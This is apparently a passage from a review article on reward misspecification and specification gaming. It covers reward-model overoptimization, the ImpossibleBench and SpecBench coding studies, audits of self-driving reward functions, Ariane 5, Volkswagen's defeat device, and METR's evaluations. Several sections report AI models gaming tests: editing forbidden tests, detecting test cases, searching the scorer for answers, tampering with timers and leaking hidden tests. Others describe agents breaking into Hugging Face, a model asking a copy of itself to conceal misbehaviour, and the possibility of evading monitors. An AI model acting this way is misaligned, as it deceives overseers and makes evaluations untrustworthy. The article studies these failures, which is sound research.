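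Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on data. With *M* comparisons and a KL of *K*, it grows roughly as

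√min(ln *M*, *K*).

Once *K* is larger than about ln *M*, further optimisation can achieve little and may do harm. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles ln *M* but raises the possible gain by only 41%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, although a model again supplied the gold score.

A larger proxy is also not always more reliable when the models come from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one built to exploit the score. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than several much smaller ones.

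### Tests that contradict the task

The experiments of 2017 and 2022 used small networks and GPT-3 models. By 2025, programmers were asking language models to write code until a set of tests passed, which makes the tests a proxy for the written task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing coding problems so that the tests contradict the task. One version changes a single expected result, so that a test might require 3 where the correct answer is 2. The other keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. A correct program fails in both versions, and the instructions tell the models to prioritize the task over the tests, so every pass counts as gaming.

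Zhong and colleagues used 103 short problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. They checked the altered repair tests by running them on the original repair and on the unrepaired program, and removed any test that either one passed.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the repairs with one changed result and 54% of those with a contradictory pair. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed result. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted calls and returned different answers to the same input. In one case, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, which let it pass a test that required two different values.

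These percentages apply only to problems with no honest solution, so they do not measure how often GPT-5 games ordinary tests, most of which a correct program can pass.

Changing the instructions had a large effect on the short problems but a much smaller one on the repairs. All the figures below come from problems in which two tests contradict each other.

| Change | Model | Gaming before | Gaming after |
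|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a human, repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human, repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions already told the models to stop if they found a flawed test. But the program that ran the experiment required a fixed number of turns and reported each failed test back to the model, so the models had no way to stop. This probably explains why adding a way to stop helped so much more than the wording did, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

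Hiding the tests almost eliminated gaming, but the models also solved fewer of the original problems. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original problems and prevented models from editing them, though models could still write code that recognised a test. Zhong and colleagues also had other language models look for gaming, and these caught 86–89% of cases in the short problems but only 42–65% in the repairs.

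Clearer tasks reduced gaming in other experiments too. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more gaming on ambiguous programming problems than on unambiguous ones, for all three coding agents it compared. Çağatan and Zhao told a Qwen3 model to complete laps in a boat-race gridworld, where it could also earn the reward by stepping back and forth on one square. This instruction raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A reasoning model from the same family scored 48 without any description of the goal, so the missing instruction was only part of the problem.

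### Do more capable systems game more?

Some evidence suggests that more capable models game their objectives more. The larger networks in the traffic simulator gamed more than the small ones, and Zhong and colleagues report that stronger models generally had higher rates. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an apparent threshold, with a rate of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45–50% for models with 7 or 8 billion.

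Other results show no effect or the opposite one. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters using the same proxy. Both had almost the same KL at the peak gold score and almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Newer Claude models gamed less on ImpossibleBench than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's reasoning models also gamed less as they improved, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates of gaming on ambiguous problems.

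*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study in this second group, gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a user would. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, and longer searches did not remove it. It grew with project size, from at most 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code to 100 for some above 25,000.

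Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which is too broad a label. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent can also have a gap because it builds each feature honestly and fails to make them work together. That is a specification failure without gaming, and weaker models would probably have it more often. The result shows that stronger models write better software, but it is less informative about whether they exploit tests.

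The remaining disagreement is partly about how much room each experiment leaves for honest success. Suppose a system games only after an honest attempt fails. Then

rate of gaming = P(honest attempt fails) × P(finds an exploit) × P(uses it).

Greater capability lowers the first factor and raises the second. Suppose that systems use every exploit they find. With invented figures, a weak system might game at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, a moderately capable one at 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and a strong one at 0.1 × 1 = 10%. An experimenter who tested only the weak and moderate systems would conclude that capability makes gaming worse, while one who tested only the moderate and strong systems would conclude the opposite.

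ImpossibleBench fixes the chance that an honest attempt fails at 1, so greater capability can show up only as a greater ability to exploit the tests. This also explains why difficulty had opposite effects in two experiments. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles with built-in loopholes, and most gamed more as the puzzles got harder. On ImpossibleBench, models gamed more on the problems that had been easier in their original form. Making a solvable puzzle harder raises the chance that an honest attempt fails. An impossible problem has no honest solution, so a difficult codebase only makes the exploit harder to write.

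The third factor depends on training and instructions as much as on ability. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, one Llama 3 model scored highest at predicting what the evaluator would accept, but gamed less than the other instruction-tuned models. The large effects of wording and of an exit on ImpossibleBench also fall under this factor, because neither change made GPT-5 less able to find an exploit.

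So greater capability probably reduces gaming on tasks that a system has mastered and may increase it on tasks at the edge of its ability. *EvilGenie* found falling rates of gaming but also leaves open the possibility that systems now game harder problems instead.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now write reward functions for robot control. In Eureka, a 2023 system, GPT-4 writes several reward functions as code, reinforcement learning trains a controller on each, and GPT-4 revises the code based on the results. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards were on a par with those of human experts in 83% of 29 tasks.

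That figure depends on a separate measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka cannot define good performance and relies on a human-built measure. Eureka experiments therefore record two scores, like those in the traffic simulator. But the search also uses the success measure to choose between reward functions, so that measure is a proxy too. If the measure is flawed, the search can favour reward functions that exploit the flaw, and the 83% would include them as successes.

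According to *RDA* (2026), Eureka revises its code using only the minimum, mean and maximum of each part of the reward, while RDA also examines images of the robot's movements. Images would have exposed Krcah's somersaulting poles, whose height scores looked excellent, but not necessarily the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes a version of Eureka in which an agent based on GPT-6 Astra first builds the task and the evaluator. The agent fixes the interface to the evaluator before the search for a reward begins, so the search cannot improve a score by changing how it is measured. But any fault that the agent wrote into the evaluator affects every candidate, and unless people check the evaluator separately, there is no independent true objective to compare it with. The search tries only four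 reward functions per task, far fewer than the original Eureka, so it has few chances to exploit such a fault.

### What a constructed proxy leaves out

Pan and colleagues chose nine proxies that they knew to be wrong, so the five failures they found do not estimate how often reward functions fail. A different nine could have produced two failures or eight. To turn the ImpossibleBench results into a rate for ordinary programming, one would need to know how often real tests contradict the task and how visible the contradiction is.

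Experiments with a constructed proxy also need a true objective that a computer can calculate. Designers often lack one, for example when they want a recommendation system to improve its users' well-being. Experiments provide the least evidence about these cases, where nobody would see the true score fall.

Finally, experimenters can only build in mistakes they have thought of. A missing criterion or a wrong weight is easy to imagine, but Feldt would have prevented the overflow in the force calculation if it had been easy to foresee. Pan and colleagues also found an unplanned mistake. One of their Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points, so this proxy appears among the harmless ones. But some controllers exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran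 on, and they earned a high proxy reward without flying anywhere.

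## How people write reward functions, and the mistakes they make

To find out which mistakes designers make, researchers have read published reward functions and watched people write new ones.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) audits 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten as "focus papers" and worked out their full reward functions, mostly by writing to the papers' authors.

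They then applied eight sanity checks. The first four in the table identify flaws, and the other four only raise warnings.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they do no harm? | 13 of 19 papers clearly included hints; none of the 8 focus papers among them discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
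| Risk tolerance | How many crashes are acceptable under the reward? | More than a drunk teenage driver has, in 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Do trained controllers exploit the reward? | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms cover the same outcome? | No count |
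| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward after watching a controller learn? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

The hints usually describe good driving habits. One reward function penalised every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Another, for a racing game, rewarded staying in the middle of the track. Its designers noticed that the car then never took the best line, which is the subtle loophole in the table.

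A reward term that measures results can also measure them badly. If the reward for progress is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues prefer the second taxi.

The test of preference order compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher total reward. The tenth was left out because collisions were impossible in its task. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash injures nobody.

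The reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, is an extreme case. The car gains 1 point for each metre of progress. It loses 0.00002 points for total damage, on the 0-to-1 damage scale that Knox and colleagues describe, and 2 points for ending up entirely in the opposite lane. Ignoring a small term for speed, a car that drives 500 metres and then crashes in the opposite lane scores about 498 points, while a parked car scores none. A car that crashes this way outscores a parked one once it has covered slightly more than two metres.

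### How many kilometres make up for a crash

The remaining two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Let *S*, *P* and *C* be the total rewards for a successful trip, a parked car and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score equally when *n* successful trips make up for one crash:

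*n* × (*S* − *P*) = *P* − *C*, so *n* = (*P* − *C*) / (*S* − *P*).

Isele and colleagues published one of these reward functions in 2018, for cars crossing an intersection. Reaching the other side earns 1 point, a collision costs 10, and every step of 0.2 seconds costs 0.01. Knox and colleagues assume a turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds for the parked car. The totals are

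*S* = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

*C* = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

*P* = −100 × 0.01 = −1,

so *n* = 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5.1 successful turns. Adding the half-turn that ends in the crash gives 5.6 turns, or roughly 110 metres. A car that crashed every 150 metres would score better than one that never moved.

The other reward function belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system by Cai and colleagues (2019) for driving through crowds. Its penalty for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle is 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At the average speed of 1.35 m/s, a collision costs about 2,326 points. The same calculation gives 25 successful trips of 40 metres, or 1.02 km per crash. (The article's appendix prints a crash total of −515.71, which is too small for this penalty, but its final figure is correct.)

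Using police-reported crashes in the United States, Knox and colleagues estimate that a car crashing once every 1.02 km would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. They assume that drinking multiplies the risk of a crash by 37. These figures imply that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km and a sober one about once every 75,000 km. The human figures omit unreported minor collisions, but those could hardly account for a 2,000-fold difference.

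The result depends on the penalty for staying parked. If there were no penalty for waiting, the intersection reward would require about 260 metres per crash instead of 110, which is still absurd. The LeTS-Drive figure is more sensitive to this penalty. That reward has no bonus for arriving and subtracts 1 point per second. Knox and colleagues stop counting the parked car's time after 120 seconds, although the original training had no such limit. Without the limit, a crash would score better than standing still for more than about 39 minutes.

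### Trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a controller, watched it, and changed the reward until they were satisfied with its driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function and found that 92% had used trial and error to design it.

They then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A program has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants, mostly graduate students at four US universities, had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination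 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward function. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so the other 53% misspecified the task.

One participant wrote a reward function whose best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Each reward looks sensible on its own: 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. Food can be nine steps away, and a program has only a 39% chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty. Once it is thirsty it cannot eat, and it receives −1 for each step back to the water while hungry. If it stays at the water, it receives 0.3 on most steps.

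In their comments, 83% of participants rated how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this focus on individual states the main cause of the invalid rewards.

They also looked for overfitting, in which a reward function suits one algorithm or setting and works badly with others. Of 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. That share may be too high. A function counted as better if it produced 20,000 more steps without hunger, only 2% of the million steps in a training run, and with about nine comparisons per person, some differences of that size could have arisen by chance. Other differences were much larger. With an algorithm called DDQN,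 one participant's discarded function produced 138,092 steps without hunger, while the submitted one produced 1,031.

In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 reward functions from the study. One function produced 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. They retested it because the gap was so large. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, so luck explained only part of the original gap.

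They compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of reward functions in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. Tau between the rankings from two algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, so a reward function's rank with one algorithm did little to predict its rank with another.

### Scoring a reward function against a person's judgement

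Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use the same statistic to compare a reward function with a person. The person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by total reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(*A* − *D*) / √((*A* + *D* + *X*)(*A* + *D* + *Y*)),

where *A* is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, *D* the number on which they disagree, *X* the number tied only under the reward, and *Y* the number tied only for the person. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged does not affect the score, provided the examples start from the same conditions.

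Suppose a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car with a 10% chance of crashing then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than the parked car, though a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward function ranks the other five pairs of these four options as the person would, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score is fairly high because the formula gives no extra weight to the one wrong pair, even though that pair concerns a serious risk of a crash.

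Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked which function in each pair would suit a domain expert. A ranking of 12 examples represented the expert's preferences. Participants chose the function that trained better controllers 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it, and they rated the work as easier with the score. Three participants made no mistakes even without it. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study did not test what happens when an expert is inconsistent or wrong.

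Choosing between two finished functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see the total reward for each example, and six also saw the alignment score. Controllers trained on the final rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it.

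The second average has a standard error of 20 points. With five people, this is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled to about 40%. Tuning was slow either way, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

The coefficient and the driving checks compare a formula with human judgement, so they might not reveal a fault in the evaluator like the one in Feldt's simulator.

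### Rewards drafted by language models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that reward functions written by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 also sometimes failed to account for how rewards add up. In a puzzle where a program must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, one draft gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The program learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. Other drafts got the interface wrong, for example by confusing the codes for different actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface in full, so they were partly due to poor instructions.

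The table gives success rates for five of the 13 tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first draft | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Key and door, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |

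The model's draft reward functions helped on tasks that the program had almost no chance of learning without extra reward, but they made results worse on tasks that it could often learn anyway. In the four-room task, the human designers' reward also made results worse.

Revising the drafts after short test runs raised success on the corridor task to 86.7%. Success was 11.5% when Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numbers from those runs, without describing typical mistakes.

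### What companies do

None of these studies covers reward functions used in industry. Knox and colleagues read research papers, and at least eight of the ten focus papers describe controllers trained in simulation, where crashes do no harm. A company with cars on public roads has far stronger reasons to check its rewards. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the audit on a commercial system, since nine of the ten focus papers left out details that only their authors could supply.

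The user studies are small, and most participants came from universities. The 30 people in the Hungry Thirsty study were not a random sample, and even if they had been, 16 invalid rewards would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 34% and 72%. An hour with a toy problem also differs from months on a product. The study does show that people with training in reinforcement learning can misjudge a reward made of four numbers. Industrial teams write more complicated rewards and have more time to test them, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

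### Rewards as training tools

Many designers would reply that a reward function is only a training tool. On this view, it does not have to express anyone's preferences as long as the controller learns quickly and then performs well by some other measure, such as the share of trips completed. A realistic crash penalty can hinder training, because a car that is still learning crashes constantly and may learn never to move.

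*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) supports part of this reply. It treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The Hungry Thirsty results fit that view, since many rewards that were valid in the easy layout failed in the hard one.

The reply is reasonable when designers judge the result separately, and most of the focus papers with shaping used other measures of performance. But Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final controller for longer than the controllers they watch while tuning, so a reward that looked harmless during tuning may cause trouble later.

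Learning speed does not explain all the added rewards. Every algorithm available in the Hungry Thirsty study could learn from a simple count of steps without hunger, yet 97% of participants added something else. That count alone was the best of the 107 reward functions for two of the four algorithms. However, participants could win a bonus for cumulative performance, which gave them a reason to favour fast learning.

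Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one tuned to help the algorithm learn. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The sanity checks would then apply to the reward that states the task, and a low penalty early in training would be an ordinary engineering choice. None of the eight focus papers that used shaping explicitly separated the two rewards.

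## What has been seen in systems in use

In the aircraft overflow, the evaluator had a fault and the search kept whatever exploited it. Outside research simulators, either can occur alone. A wrong number can destroy a machine that nobody is optimising, and engineers can tune a machine to a particular test even when the test's instruments work correctly. Both now occur together in language-model agents, although most of the evidence comes from evaluations of the models rather than from customers' use of them.

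### Ariane 5: a bad number without an optimiser

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The failure took a few seconds:

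1. A routine in each unit calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped in the next 72-millisecond data cycle.
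4. The active unit had sent a diagnostic pattern in place of attitude data, and the main computer read the pattern as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of motion, the boosters tore loose, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

The attitude data no longer described what was happening, as with the force in Feldt's simulator. But nobody had trained or selected the software on a score, so the error was not a result of optimizing for one. The code came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The fault caused harm on Ariane 5 because that rocket builds up horizontal velocity faster early in its flight.

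The routine aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but the designers of earlier Ariane rockets had kept it running for 50 seconds in case a countdown stopped at the last moment. This had been useful once, in 1989. On the Ariane 5 flight, the routine would have switched off about ten seconds after it failed.

Engineers had also looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal value, and the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data.

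The software detected this overflow as an error, unlike the possible overflow in Feldt's simulator. If the value had silently wrapped around, it would probably have done no harm, since nothing needed it after lift-off. The Inquiry Board considers the decision to shut down fatal. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, in which a healthy standby unit takes over, but identical software fails on both units at once.

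The programme's tests and reviews led to thousands of corrections, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), but they missed the fault. The full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the two units. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it. The Inquiry Board judged that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the problem.

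Ariane 5 is therefore good evidence that a number too large for its storage can pass professional review and reach the control loop of a real vehicle, but it provides no evidence about gaming. Unlike the braking programs' perfect scores, the Ariane 5 failure was obvious, and engineers began to investigate at once.

### Volkswagen: a controller that people tuned to the test

Every car model sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets federal emission standards. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators want low emissions on real roads and use the laboratory result as a proxy.

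A team from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on five routes in California with portable emissions instruments on board (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). California's regulator tested two of the cars in its laboratory on the official test cycle. The table shows the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. The limit was about 0.043 g/km, and the last column converts multiples of the limit into g/km.

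| Car | Official cycle | Road, as a multiple of the limit | Road, approximate g/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 | 0.22 to 0.87 |
| C | Not tested | At or below 1, but about 10 on hilly routes | Up to about 0.43 |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with warm engines, while the official cycle includes a cold start. Cold engines normally emit more, so this difference should have made emissions lower on the road.

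The measurements did not establish a cause. Car A emitted more while burning soot out of its particle filter, which may have kept its nitrogen oxide trap from regenerating. Car B met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Car C also exceeded the limit tenfold on hills. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have suspected poor engineering. Thompson and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

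Cars A and B were Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015). The results led the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate further. CARB's statement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (18 September 2015) says that the company admitted to the software after both agencies demanded an explanation.

Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the EPA's description of how the software behind the scandal worked. The engine computer monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test procedure, it ran a "dyno calibration", named after the rollers used in the test, and emissions met the limits. Otherwise it ran a "road calibration" that made the emission controls less effective, and nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the compliant level.

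The laboratory instruments correctly measured the exhaust emissions, but the test was so predictable that software could recognise it. The written rules were better than the test, because the Clean Air Act already banned devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving. Software that broke those rules could still pass the evaluation as long as the manufacturer did not declare it.

Repeating the official test would not have revealed Volkswagen's software, since routine surveillance testing showed no problem with the cars and independent road tests did (Yacobucci, 2015, Congressional Research Service). The affected models went back to 2009, so cars with the software passed the official test for about six years. The first notice covered roughly 482,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final total of about 590,000, including models with larger engines that emitted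 up to nine times the limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

In this case people did the optimising, and they had a commercial interest in the certificate, so Campbell's law applies to them directly. The case shows that a mass-produced controller can behave differently under test and in use for years without its official evaluator noticing. It does not show that an automatic search would have produced the same switch, though Ofria's digital organisms had already evolved a similar difference without anyone intending it.

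### Language-model agents that look for the scorer

A language-model agent that can run commands and edit files can find a weakness in its test environment and use it within a single attempt, without an engineer writing the exploit.

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, described a series of such cases in June 2025. OpenAI's model o3 gamed its task in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set mostly of software tasks. On one RE-Bench problem it did so in every attempt. On another, where the task was to write faster code for a graphics processor, o3 wrote a program that searched the running scorer for the correct answer, returned that answer and interfered with the timer.

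METR suggested that the rates differed because models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. That is plausible, though the two sets of tasks also differ in subject and difficulty.

A year later, gaming was common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

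In both examples, the model sought out a weakness in the evaluator. Neither is reward tampering, because the model obtained information about the answer but did not change the scoring process. The o3 program went further by interfering with the timer.

Feldt's search used scores to breed new programs, whereas METR's evaluation left GPT-5.6 Sol's parameters unchanged. During each attempt, the model looked for a way to pass. It presumably became inclined to look for exploits during earlier training, when it may have earned reward by similar means.

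In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the main motive seemed to be interest in how the scorer worked.

### One model, three measurements

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

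An invented example shows why it matters how cheating counts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90%, 50% and 10%, and the time horizon is 4 hours.

If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the success rates become 9 in 10, 5 in 7 and 1 in 3. A straight line between the rates at 4 and 16 hours, with time on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 9 hours, which is the new horizon. That figure depends heavily on the three attempts left at 16 hours. If one of the two honest failures had been a success, the rate there would have been 67%, and the horizon would have been longer than any task in the set.

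If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80% and 80%. They never fall to 50%, so estimating the horizon requires extending a nearly flat line far beyond the longest task. A tiny change in the line's slope moves the estimate by days or weeks.

METR's real results follow the same pattern:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
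| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Estimates from the same model and the same attempts differ by a factor of more than 20. After discarding the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

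Counting a cheat as a failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, which matters to someone who wants to use it for that kind of work. But this rule can understate the model's ability, because it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting a cheat as a success can greatly overstate that ability. Finding a stored answer may take ten minutes, but the model would get credit for a task that takes a person a full day.

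If METR detected every cheat, the results under these two rules would roughly bound the model's ability without cheating, because one rule counts every cheating attempt as a failure and the other counts every one as a success. The bounds, 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, are too far apart to be useful.

Discarding the attempts with detected cheating assumes that the remaining attempts are typical of those removed, which is hard to defend. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. Undetected cheating counts as a success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

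The rule for scoring cheating also affects comparisons between models. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If two models are equally capable without cheating, the one that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon when cheating counts as failure and a longer one when it counts as success. A difference in time horizon between models can therefore reflect a difference in how readily they cheat, how well METR catches it, or how skilled they are.

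METR still reached a judgement about risk, concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR could check the scores only against its own measurement, which was unusable. The trend is a reasonable guide, but it would be least reliable for a model that departed from it.

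### When the detected rate falls

A count of detected cheating is also a score, and it can fail in the same ways as other scores. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had shared incidents from its internal use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took the fact that OpenAI had found these incidents as a sign that it would also detect worse tendencies.

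But METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because the models might have improved or might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of attempts and the monitors catch half of the cases, for a detected rate of 10%. The detected rate would drop to 4% if the model cheated in only 8% of attempts, or if it cheated as often as before but the monitors caught only one case in five. METR considers it impossible to tell these explanations apart in a traditional test before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

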